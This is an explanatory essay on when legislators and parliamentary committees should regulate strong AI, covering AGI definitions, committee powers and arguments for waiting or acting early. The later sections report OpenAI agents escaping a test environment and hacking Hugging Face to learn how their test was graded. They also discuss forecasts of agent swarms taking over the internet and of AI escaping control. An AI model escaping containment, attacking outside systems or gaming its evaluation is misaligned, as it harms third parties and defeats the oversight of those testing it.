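# Strong AI and the timing problem for legislators: when should parliamentary committees act on advancing capabilities?

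## What strong AI means, and what a parliamentary committee can do

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike software that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers now mostly call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes it as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Experts' estimates of when anyone will reach it differ by decades.

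Legislators can make rules for strong AI before it exists, wait until harm appears, or write down in advance what would make them act. Much of the early work falls to parliamentary committees, small groups of members who take evidence on a subject on behalf of the whole house. Their powers vary by country, and the event they are trying to anticipate depends on how strong AI is defined.

### Two meanings of the phrase

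"Strong AI" began in philosophy with a different meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things. He argued against the strong view with a thought experiment in which he, knowing no Chinese, is locked in a room with Chinese writing and an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, matching symbols by their shapes, and passes out answers that a reader could not tell from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that because a computer does only what he does in the room, running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

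Philosophers have argued about this ever since. One common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces several versions of this reply. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

A committee can leave open the dispute over whether machines understand, because Searle stipulates that the answers from his Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's. His argument, even if it is sound, does not limit what a system can do. A program that breaks into a bank does the same damage whether or not it understands what a bank is. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced "levels of AGI", adds the practical objection that scientists have no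 agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could tell when a system had become strong AI. The paper defines AGI by what a system can do rather than by its inner workings. Searle's question does not help a committee decide when to regulate what machines do, though it would matter to a law on whether they have interests of their own.

### One system, several verdicts

Defining strong AI by ability still leaves two things open: which people the machine has to match, and at which tasks.

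Surveys of researchers have mostly asked about "high-level machine intelligence". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say this exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that no employer has bought would still count. About a decade earlier, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term more loosely. Their questionnaire, available in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), required only a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Small changes of wording can greatly change the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked about all "occupations" instead of all "tasks", the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing them all was about 70 years later.

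Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how many tasks it can do). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, so its essays, for example, are compared with those of literate, fluent people. The higher levels, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) also sets out, require a system to outperform 90%, 99% and finally all of the comparison group. No level requires physical work, though learning new tasks is required. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI".

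The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls specialists and experienced forecasters, sets a much harder test for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The machine must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so falling short in just one would mean it isn't AGI by this definition.

Whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counts as AGI depends on which of these tests is used. That year the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4 and its rivals already were AGI, because generality is what matters and these models could handle a wide range of subjects, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues disagreed. They found models of that generation competent at short essays and simple coding but not at mathematics or factual accuracy, and a system that is often wrong is not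 yet general in a useful sense.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Range of work | Was GPT-4 AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | No fixed level of skill | Many topics, tasks and languages | Yes |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | No, only "Emerging AGI" |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers, on quality and cost | Every task | No |
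| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | No |

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) avoids a yes-or-no verdict by giving systems a percentage score across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. But an average can mislead too, since the same paper finds the abilities of current systems "jagged", very strong in some areas and very weak in others. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

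The definition of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is no more settled. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes a survey wording that describes it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. AI could outthink any one scientist years before it outperforms a whole research field, so a committee that hears a date for superintelligence should ask which definition the witness is using.

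The companies building these systems do not promise a clear moment of arrival either. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said people would probably not agree on even the year AGI arrived. The lack of sound measurement makes it harder for policymakers to design effective governance, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind.

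Nobody wrote these definitions for a statute, and most would work poorly in one. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out the requirements for a legal definition. It must cover neither too much nor too little, be precise and understandable, and ideally be easy for officials to apply and remain usable as technology advances. Schuett tested existing definitions of "AI" against these requirements and found them both too broad and too vague. "As intelligent as a person" is also vague, because people dispute what human intelligence is. He advised starting from the risk and regulating the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause it.

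*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AGI and names three capabilities that should drive policy: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research that needs no human researchers. A system could endanger national security and still fail some test of AGI because it cannot fold clothes. Focusing on specific capabilities seems right as drafting advice, and it means a law about strong AI need never use the term. Committees still need to know what the term means, because much of the forecasting evidence they receive depends on it.

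### What committees can and cannot do

In the UK Parliament, a select committee, whose members come from several parties, usually takes up a subject like this. It chooses its own inquiries, and ministers cannot stop it from opening one. It invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public and publishes a report with recommendations, most of them addressed to the government. The government normally replies within two months. It may accept a recommendation, reject it or say it is still considering it. If the reply is poor, the committee can recall the minister, seek a debate or hold another inquiry, but it cannot compel a change of policy.

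A select committee cannot make or amend a law, or give orders to a company. It can summon people and documents, but a summons has little force against someone who lives abroad, and many of the leading AI developers are based in the United States. In the House of Commons, most bills go to a different kind of committee, which the House appoints for that bill alone, and the government controls most of the time for debating legislation. So even a select committee's unanimous recommendations become law only if ministers take them up or a member manages to add them to a bill already going through Parliament.

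Committees in the US Congress handle the legislation itself. A bill goes to a standing committee, whose members can rewrite it line by line in a session called a markup and then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills that the committee never takes up die there. The same committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, so the same people gather the evidence and draft the text.

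European Parliament committees cannot formally propose laws, because in nearly all fields only the European Commission may do so. Once a proposal arrives, the responsible committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to prepare amendments, then votes on them. Its members then usually lead the negotiations with the member states' governments.

These differences affect how early a committee must act. A congressional committee that becomes convinced of a danger can start with a draft bill, but a select committee must first convince the government, and has to allow time for that as well as for the bill.

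### What counts as acting

"Acting" covers a wide range of steps, and two people can disagree about whether it is too early to act when they merely have different steps in mind. A committee can take the lightest ones alone. It can open an inquiry, question company executives, or ask for regular briefings from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that has tested advanced AI models since 2023 and has no statutory powers. Ministers can do more without new legislation: consult on possible rules, appoint a commission, pay for testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers. Binding obligations generally need a statute, which might contain any of these:

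- a duty to report serious incidents, or to notify a public body of training runs above a set amount of computation
- a duty to publish a safety plan and keep to it
- a duty to give official testers access to models
- a licence that a developer must hold before training or releasing certain models
- a power for a regulator to halt the deployment of a particular model
- a moratorium, which stops a whole class of development for everyone

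The burden on developers grows roughly in that order, but a requirement to file quarterly reports may burden a company more than a regulator's power to halt deployment if the regulator never uses that power.

Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party, discussed several of these options in a January 2026 speech, available in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*. Using the Google DeepMind levels, he judged that general AI was still at level 1, "Emerging", and that the next generation of models would probably reach level 2. He therefore asked the government to start consulting on the regulation of general systems, including whether to establish AISI in law and require companies to open their models for safety testing. He supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, a more distant prospect, but thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

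Matching the step to the level is sensible, but the choice of step depends heavily on the initial placement. Someone who shared Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view would say that AGI had arrived three years earlier and that the consultation was already late.

### The timing problem

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte et al., 2025) quotes his formulation: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, people and businesses rely on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with what legal scholars call the pacing problem, which is that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technological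 change. A legislature may therefore recognise the need for change in good time and still finish its work late.

Strong AI worsens the dilemma whether a committee acts early or late. The case for an early law rests partly on forecasts, and Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, the middle estimate may be of very little use to decision-makers. If the committee waits, it has more to undo than with a technology that stays in one industry, because a general system can enter hospitals, banks and government offices at the same time.

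The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a related problem called the "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, explaining that early action may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave societies exposed to real harm. Collingridge worried that technology would become too fixed to change. The evidence dilemma adds that rules can also become fixed, so a parliament that acts early on a mistaken picture of strong AI may be unable to correct it later.

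Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. Eguiluz and colleagues, who argue for the EU's AI Act, point out that he recommended arrangements that adapt as evidence comes in. Xavier similarly recommends acting on the best evidence available, stating the uncertainties openly, and revising the controls as more is learned. This approach is attractive, but it assumes that somebody will do the revising. A regulator with delegated powers might manage it within months, whereas a select committee can only recommend that the law be reopened and wait for the government's reply.

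## The case for waiting until harms are visible

People who want legislators to wait can argue that early laws will address the wrong problems, that existing regulators already cover most uses of AI, that costly rules favour the largest companies, or that new abilities spread slowly enough to leave time to respond. None of these arguments requires believing that strong AI is impossible or harmless. A committee should weigh them separately, because only some depend on strong AI being far off.

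Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make versions of all four arguments in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They mainly oppose using harms that nobody has yet seen to justify restrictions on who may build or release AI, and they don't advise governments to do nothing.

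### Early law may aim at the wrong target

A law has to sort things into categories, and these can go out of date while a technology is changing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite laws that label whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, "high-risk". But one system at an insurer may decide who gets paid while another only turns scanned letters into text. The industry's structure changes too. Now one company often trains a general model, a second builds a product on it, and a third uses the product. A law that overlooks this could make the first company responsible for risks in a hospital it knows nothing about.

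Narayanan and Kapoor add that these examples call for flexible regulation rather than none. Some early rules have even helped a technology spread. A US law gave electronic signatures legal force in 2000, and drone registrations rose rapidly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. The "wrong target" argument is therefore strongest against detailed duties tied to particular products but weak against a duty to report serious incidents, which a legislature can impose without knowing what the incidents will be.

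### Existing regulators already cover the uses

An employer who rejects candidates because of their race breaks equality law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. Much of what people fear from AI would happen in fields that already have a regulator, and that regulator knows the field better than a new AI authority would. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars in the United States, where several authorities gathered evidence and set standards while keeping the power to revoke a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence, which was a large part of why it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

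The UK government has based its policy on this argument, much as a House of Lords committee advised in 2018. Asked in January 2026 what safeguards the government planned, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In April he said that the "vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament). Lord Leong, answering for the government in the Lords in February, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, but still promised legislation only "where necessary" and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament).

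"Vast majority" allows for exceptions, but Narayan did not name them. The April question was about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. He answered that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings led companies to make changes before release, but AISI cannot require either the tests or the changes. The doctrine is weakest for systems with these capabilities, because no sector regulator oversees a criminal who uses a model to break into a network, and developers run internal tests before there is any "use" to regulate.

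Even where waiting for visible harms works, it does not justify delaying laws on harms that already exist. A legal scholar points out in a review in the online journal Jotwell that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes or misinformation.

### Costly rules favour large incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. In his classic 1971 account, George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation and shape it to keep competitors out. Capture can happen without lobbying, because many compliance costs are fixed. If a licence costs £5 million, a company with £10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of that revenue on it, while one with £10 million spends half. In 2024, another Lords committee raised the danger of capture in AI policy.

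Narayanan and Kapoor think concentration is also a safety problem. They object to "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They argue that such policies would leave fewer suppliers, so more products would rely on the same model and one flaw would expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of a few companies would have the access needed to study the most capable models closely.

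This is a good objection to licensing but a weaker one to lighter duties, from which a legislature can exempt small developers. Companies also do not always behave as the theory predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-interested companies were among the opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047.

### Abilities spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* centres on the argument that there will be time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, such as large language models, building applications that use them, and adoption, when a person or firm decides to use those applications. Each stage has its own speed limit, and society feels the effects only after all three.

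In fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns limit how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have reason to be cautious. A tool for detecting sepsis, made by the health-records company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

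In other fields, organisations have to change before a new tool is worth much. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around the production line. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but the British minister Blair McDougall described much the same pattern in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), saying that business use was "quite widespread but quite shallow".

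Slow adoption would let legislators respond as they did to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. New curbs followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. But that crash was survivable, and people could see it happening. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media was different. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. A committee that waits for visible harm may wait a long time if the harm is hard to trace.

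Much better AI might weaken some of the speed limits. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations, which takes time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked what would happen if future systems could carry over what they had learned in areas where data is easy to collect. If they could, one of the main limits would weaken, but the others, such as office routines, professional rules and distrust, would remain.

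### Why AGI would not be a milestone

If AI's effects depend on applications and adoption, the day a laboratory first builds AGI need not be a turning point. Narayanan and Kapoor add that what counts as AGI keeps changing under one common definition, a system that can do every economically valuable task. When machines take over a task, its price falls, people turn to work that machines cannot yet do, and different tasks become valuable. Test scores are also a poor guide to whether AGI has arrived. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge and is weak evidence of whether a model can practise law.

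*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, concludes that for policymakers, a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event". That seems right, given how widely definitions of AGI differ. The argument is less convincing for particular abilities, because a model that can find and exploit flaws in most banks' software matters on the day someone obtains it, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

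### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A resilience policy is put in place before harm occurs, but it aims to limit the damage and leaves AI development mostly alone. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so they would put the defences against phishing (the use of fake emails to steal passwords) in email filters, browsers and staff training. They would also improve the screening of orders for dangerous materials to protect against biological attack.

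Advocates of waiting reject prevention partly because they think nobody can put a sound probability on an AI catastrophe. There is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. They also believe that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

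Narayanan and Kapoor support several measures that they say would help however AI develops, including incident reporting, transparency requirements for developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Several of these normally need a statute, so a committee that cites Narayanan and Kapoor as a reason to do nothing has misread them.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had praised an earlier essay by the same writers but asked what would follow if it was wrong. Thompson worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought they might justify "extraordinary" regulation. The paper calls an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people on the basis of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or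 bypasses the normal process of government. It cites encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The same essay concedes two points that weaken its case. Attackers do not have to go through slow organisational adoption as companies do, so the argument from slow spread does not apply to them. Governments have also invested little in resilience, which needs many agencies to work together. If that does not change, a country that has declined to restrict AI may also be unprepared for it.

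### What its defenders have said since the summer of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. This is hard to reconcile with part of the normal-technology thesis, as summarised in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), that benefits and risks are realised "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents when they attacked.

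Defenders of waiting reply that giving agents tools and an insecure enclosure is a kind of deployment, and that better security might have stopped them. A University of Sydney commentary likewise blamed a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and found no sign of an emerging superintelligence. Even so, a regulator that looks only at the point of use would not have been monitoring the agents.

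Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offered what they called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Their position had partly changed by November, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They now want early warning of it, whereas the 2025 essay treated it as a possibility that would probably arrive gradually and would not alter the main argument.

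Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace, and still want resilience at the centre of policy. Their first tests found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. *At a glance* describes this as early evidence from two case studies. That is too little evidence to support a long delay.

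### The argument from competition

President Trump opposed new rules in September 2026 for a different reason, that a country which slows its own companies gives the lead to its rivals. His administration had titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down that September, Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, as ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* recounts. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, September 2026) reported his alternative. In Britain, the Conservative Lord Ranger made a milder version of Trump's argument in the February debate, speaking of a "global battle" for AI business and saying that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all.

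Someone who is waiting for visible harm will act when it appears, but someone who opposes regulation for fear of falling behind a rival has the same reason to oppose it after an accident, because the rival is still there. This competitive argument also doesn't depend on strong AI being distant. Those who accept it have more reason to press ahead if strong AI is close.

### How much evidence is enough?

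Rules restrict people, so lawmakers ought to be able to show why a rule is needed. Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy multiplied in 2024, while California debated SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to write and follow safety plans. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed that many of the people making these calls doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe. But the idea also has serious academic support. Twenty researchers, including Narayanan, signed *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal *Science* in 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) draws on that paper, among others.

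Waiting becomes a problem when a committee accepts only past harm as proof of danger. If it will act against AI-assisted biological weapons only after someone has used one, it will wait until then whether the danger is real or imaginary, and no evidence it hears beforehand can change that decision. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. They add that opponents of regulation also called for more evidence to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985.

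Those precedents show that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that AI is a similar case. By 1965 doctors had a great deal of data on smokers, while much of the worry about strong AI still rests on forecasts. Casper and colleagues, though, want the first rules to produce evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help. Each of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the UK, the EU and the United States, had substantial room to do more.

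Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies", so both camps could support a law requiring developers to disclose more about their models. They would still disagree about whether a government may hold back a model before it has caused harm.

### If strong AI is near

Two of the four arguments do not depend on when strong AI arrives. A law can regulate the wrong thing whether strong AI is three years away or thirty, and faster change would make its categories outdated sooner. Costly rules would favour large companies in either case. The first argument is a reason to keep a law's definitions easy to revise, and the second is a reason to spare small firms, but neither shows that a committee should have no law. Reduced competition also matters less as the possible harm grows.

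The argument that existing regulators can deal with AI is partly right. A medicines regulator keeps its authority over a hospital's software however capable the software becomes. But existing regulators do not fully cover crime or what happens inside developers' laboratories, and these gaps widen as models become more able to act by themselves.

Of the arguments for waiting, the claim that AI will spread slowly depends most on strong AI being far off, although Narayanan and Kapoor say that it holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They may be right about jobs and economic growth, since a firm can take years to reorganise around a machine that could do the work immediately. But a system that learned new jobs as readily as a skilled adult, as "Competent AGI" would, could do much of the adapting that firms now have to do to use AI. And there could be very little time to respond to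 deliberate attacks or to accidents during testing.

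## The case for acting before strong AI is certain

Advocates of early action argue that an AI system more capable than people could do enormous and perhaps irreversible damage if its makers lost control of it. Laws take years to write and enforce, and clear proof of the danger may come only with the damage itself. Because a legislature that waits for proof could be too late, advocates conclude that it should act on even a modest probability of such damage.

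The argument for acting early is a version of the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed for environmental threats in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. People who accept the argument still disagree about which measures are cost-effective, and so about whether it supports a reporting duty or a complete ban.

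### What witnesses told the Canadian committee

In early 2026, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons that if nobody intervened, "we're about five years away from superintelligent AI". He said that an international response would take time and that "we cannot afford to wait for more evidence that the risk is imminent" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*).

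The five-year figure was Krueger's own estimate, and specialists' forecasts differ by decades. His better reason for not waiting was that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a legislature cannot conclude from a long run of passed tests that it has time to wait, and the first conclusive evidence might be a disaster.

At another of the committee's hearings, a speaker said that the world eventually recovers from a nuclear meltdown, but that with AI smarter than people, "we may not get a second chance" (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). Another witness in the House of Commons records feared that once an AI system is good enough to build better ones, "it might already be too late".

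The easiest part of the argument to document is that law moves slowly. In a UK House of Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025), an MP complained that the Online Safety Act 2023 had left out deepfake pornography and that Parliament was only filling the gap years later. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI laboratories to agree among themselves on a slower pace, because AI was likely to advance faster than lawmakers could respond.

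In November 2025, a witness gave the Canadian committee the opposite advice, saying that "faster doesn't mean better" and that slow lawmaking is often wiser (House of Commons of Canada, 2025). The witness wanted members to look for gaps in existing law before anyone introduced another bill like Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never passed. That is good advice where a later law can repair an earlier mistake, as with deepfakes, but it doesn't address Krueger's concern about a mistake that can't be undone.

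### How small a probability is enough?

Taken literally, the precautionary argument can justify almost anything. If the possible loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any ordinary drawback of acting. In an extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, the reward multiplied by its probability is worth more than the wallet, so by this reasoning you should hand the wallet over.

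The witnesses answer that the probability is not tiny. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, told the Canadian committee that many of the people building these systems put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. The legal news site Mondaq reported that Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for aligning Anthropic's models with what people want, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. At odds like these, a committee can justify acting by the same ordinary reasoning that leads people to insure their houses against much smaller risks.

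But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such estimates have no sound basis applies fully to these figures. A committee can still ask how low the probability would have to be before a given measure stopped being worthwhile. A duty to report serious incidents is so light a burden that it would probably be worthwhile at well under 1%, while shutting down a line of research would require a much higher probability.

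The committee also needs to know how much of the risk its law would remove. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a national law removes a hundredth of that risk. The law then lowers the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, which may still be worth a great deal, but far less than removing the full 10%. Stopping AI would also lead to many preventable deaths if, as Anthropic's head Dario Amodei believes, it could cure most major diseases within ten years.

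### Lord Hunt's debate and the minister's reply

The Labour peer Lord Hunt opened a Lords debate on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026. During the debate, Lord Tarassenko placed current systems at level 1. Several peers worried that AI might evade human control, and many suggested new rules. The technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied for the government, and her speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

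In a written answer the previous November, Lloyd had said that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament). In the debate she said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, so the government needed "evidence-based foresight". She would not speculate about legislation. AISI was tracking the abilities that would help a system escape control, and a £15 million fund was supporting research on keeping AI systems controllable.

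Lloyd and the advocates of early action agree that the future of AI is uncertain, but she saw this as a reason to gather evidence, while they see it as a reason to legislate before the evidence is complete. Her position would be stronger if she had said what finding would lead the government to act.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 the head of a leading developer made much of this argument himself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that safety work could keep up. He was worried by how much faster AI had advanced since the summer, partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports his estimate that within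 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That is still a forecast, but it extends only months ahead and starts from a real attack. A sceptical committee would have to take less on trust to accept it than to accept Krueger's.

Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, which would require the US government to exempt them from competition law. He proposed that democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement similar to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles. Infobae pointed out that Anthropic promised to take only one step alone,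 which was to let outsiders monitor it.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would require companies to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first.

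In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This objection is stronger against the September plan, which relied heavily on agreement between companies, than against a law that lets a government block Anthropic's own models. The blogger thezvi criticised Amodei's reasoning in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's programme makes sense only if careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small, and thezvi thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

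### Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence

Four days before Amodei's first essay, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence outright. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such bans, drafted it. Sobel told the Commons, "No company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

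ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. Under the draft, a superintelligence is an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can defeat, get round or "render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill as introduced uses almost the same words, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition is close to Schuett's advice to start from the risk, and a court applying it would not have to decide what intelligence is.

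Most of the draft concerns "precursors", the things a developer would need or achieve on the way to superintelligence.

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make designated suppliers record who receives it, how much and, where known, why |
| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulating people, obtaining money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take set precautions against improving these skills |
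| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Make it a crime, with the same penalties as building superintelligence |

Under those penalties, a person could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Recklessness would be enough for a conviction, and a court would presume a substantial risk if a developer's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. A minister who reasonably believed that such a skill was nearing a dangerous level could also order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

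More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security.

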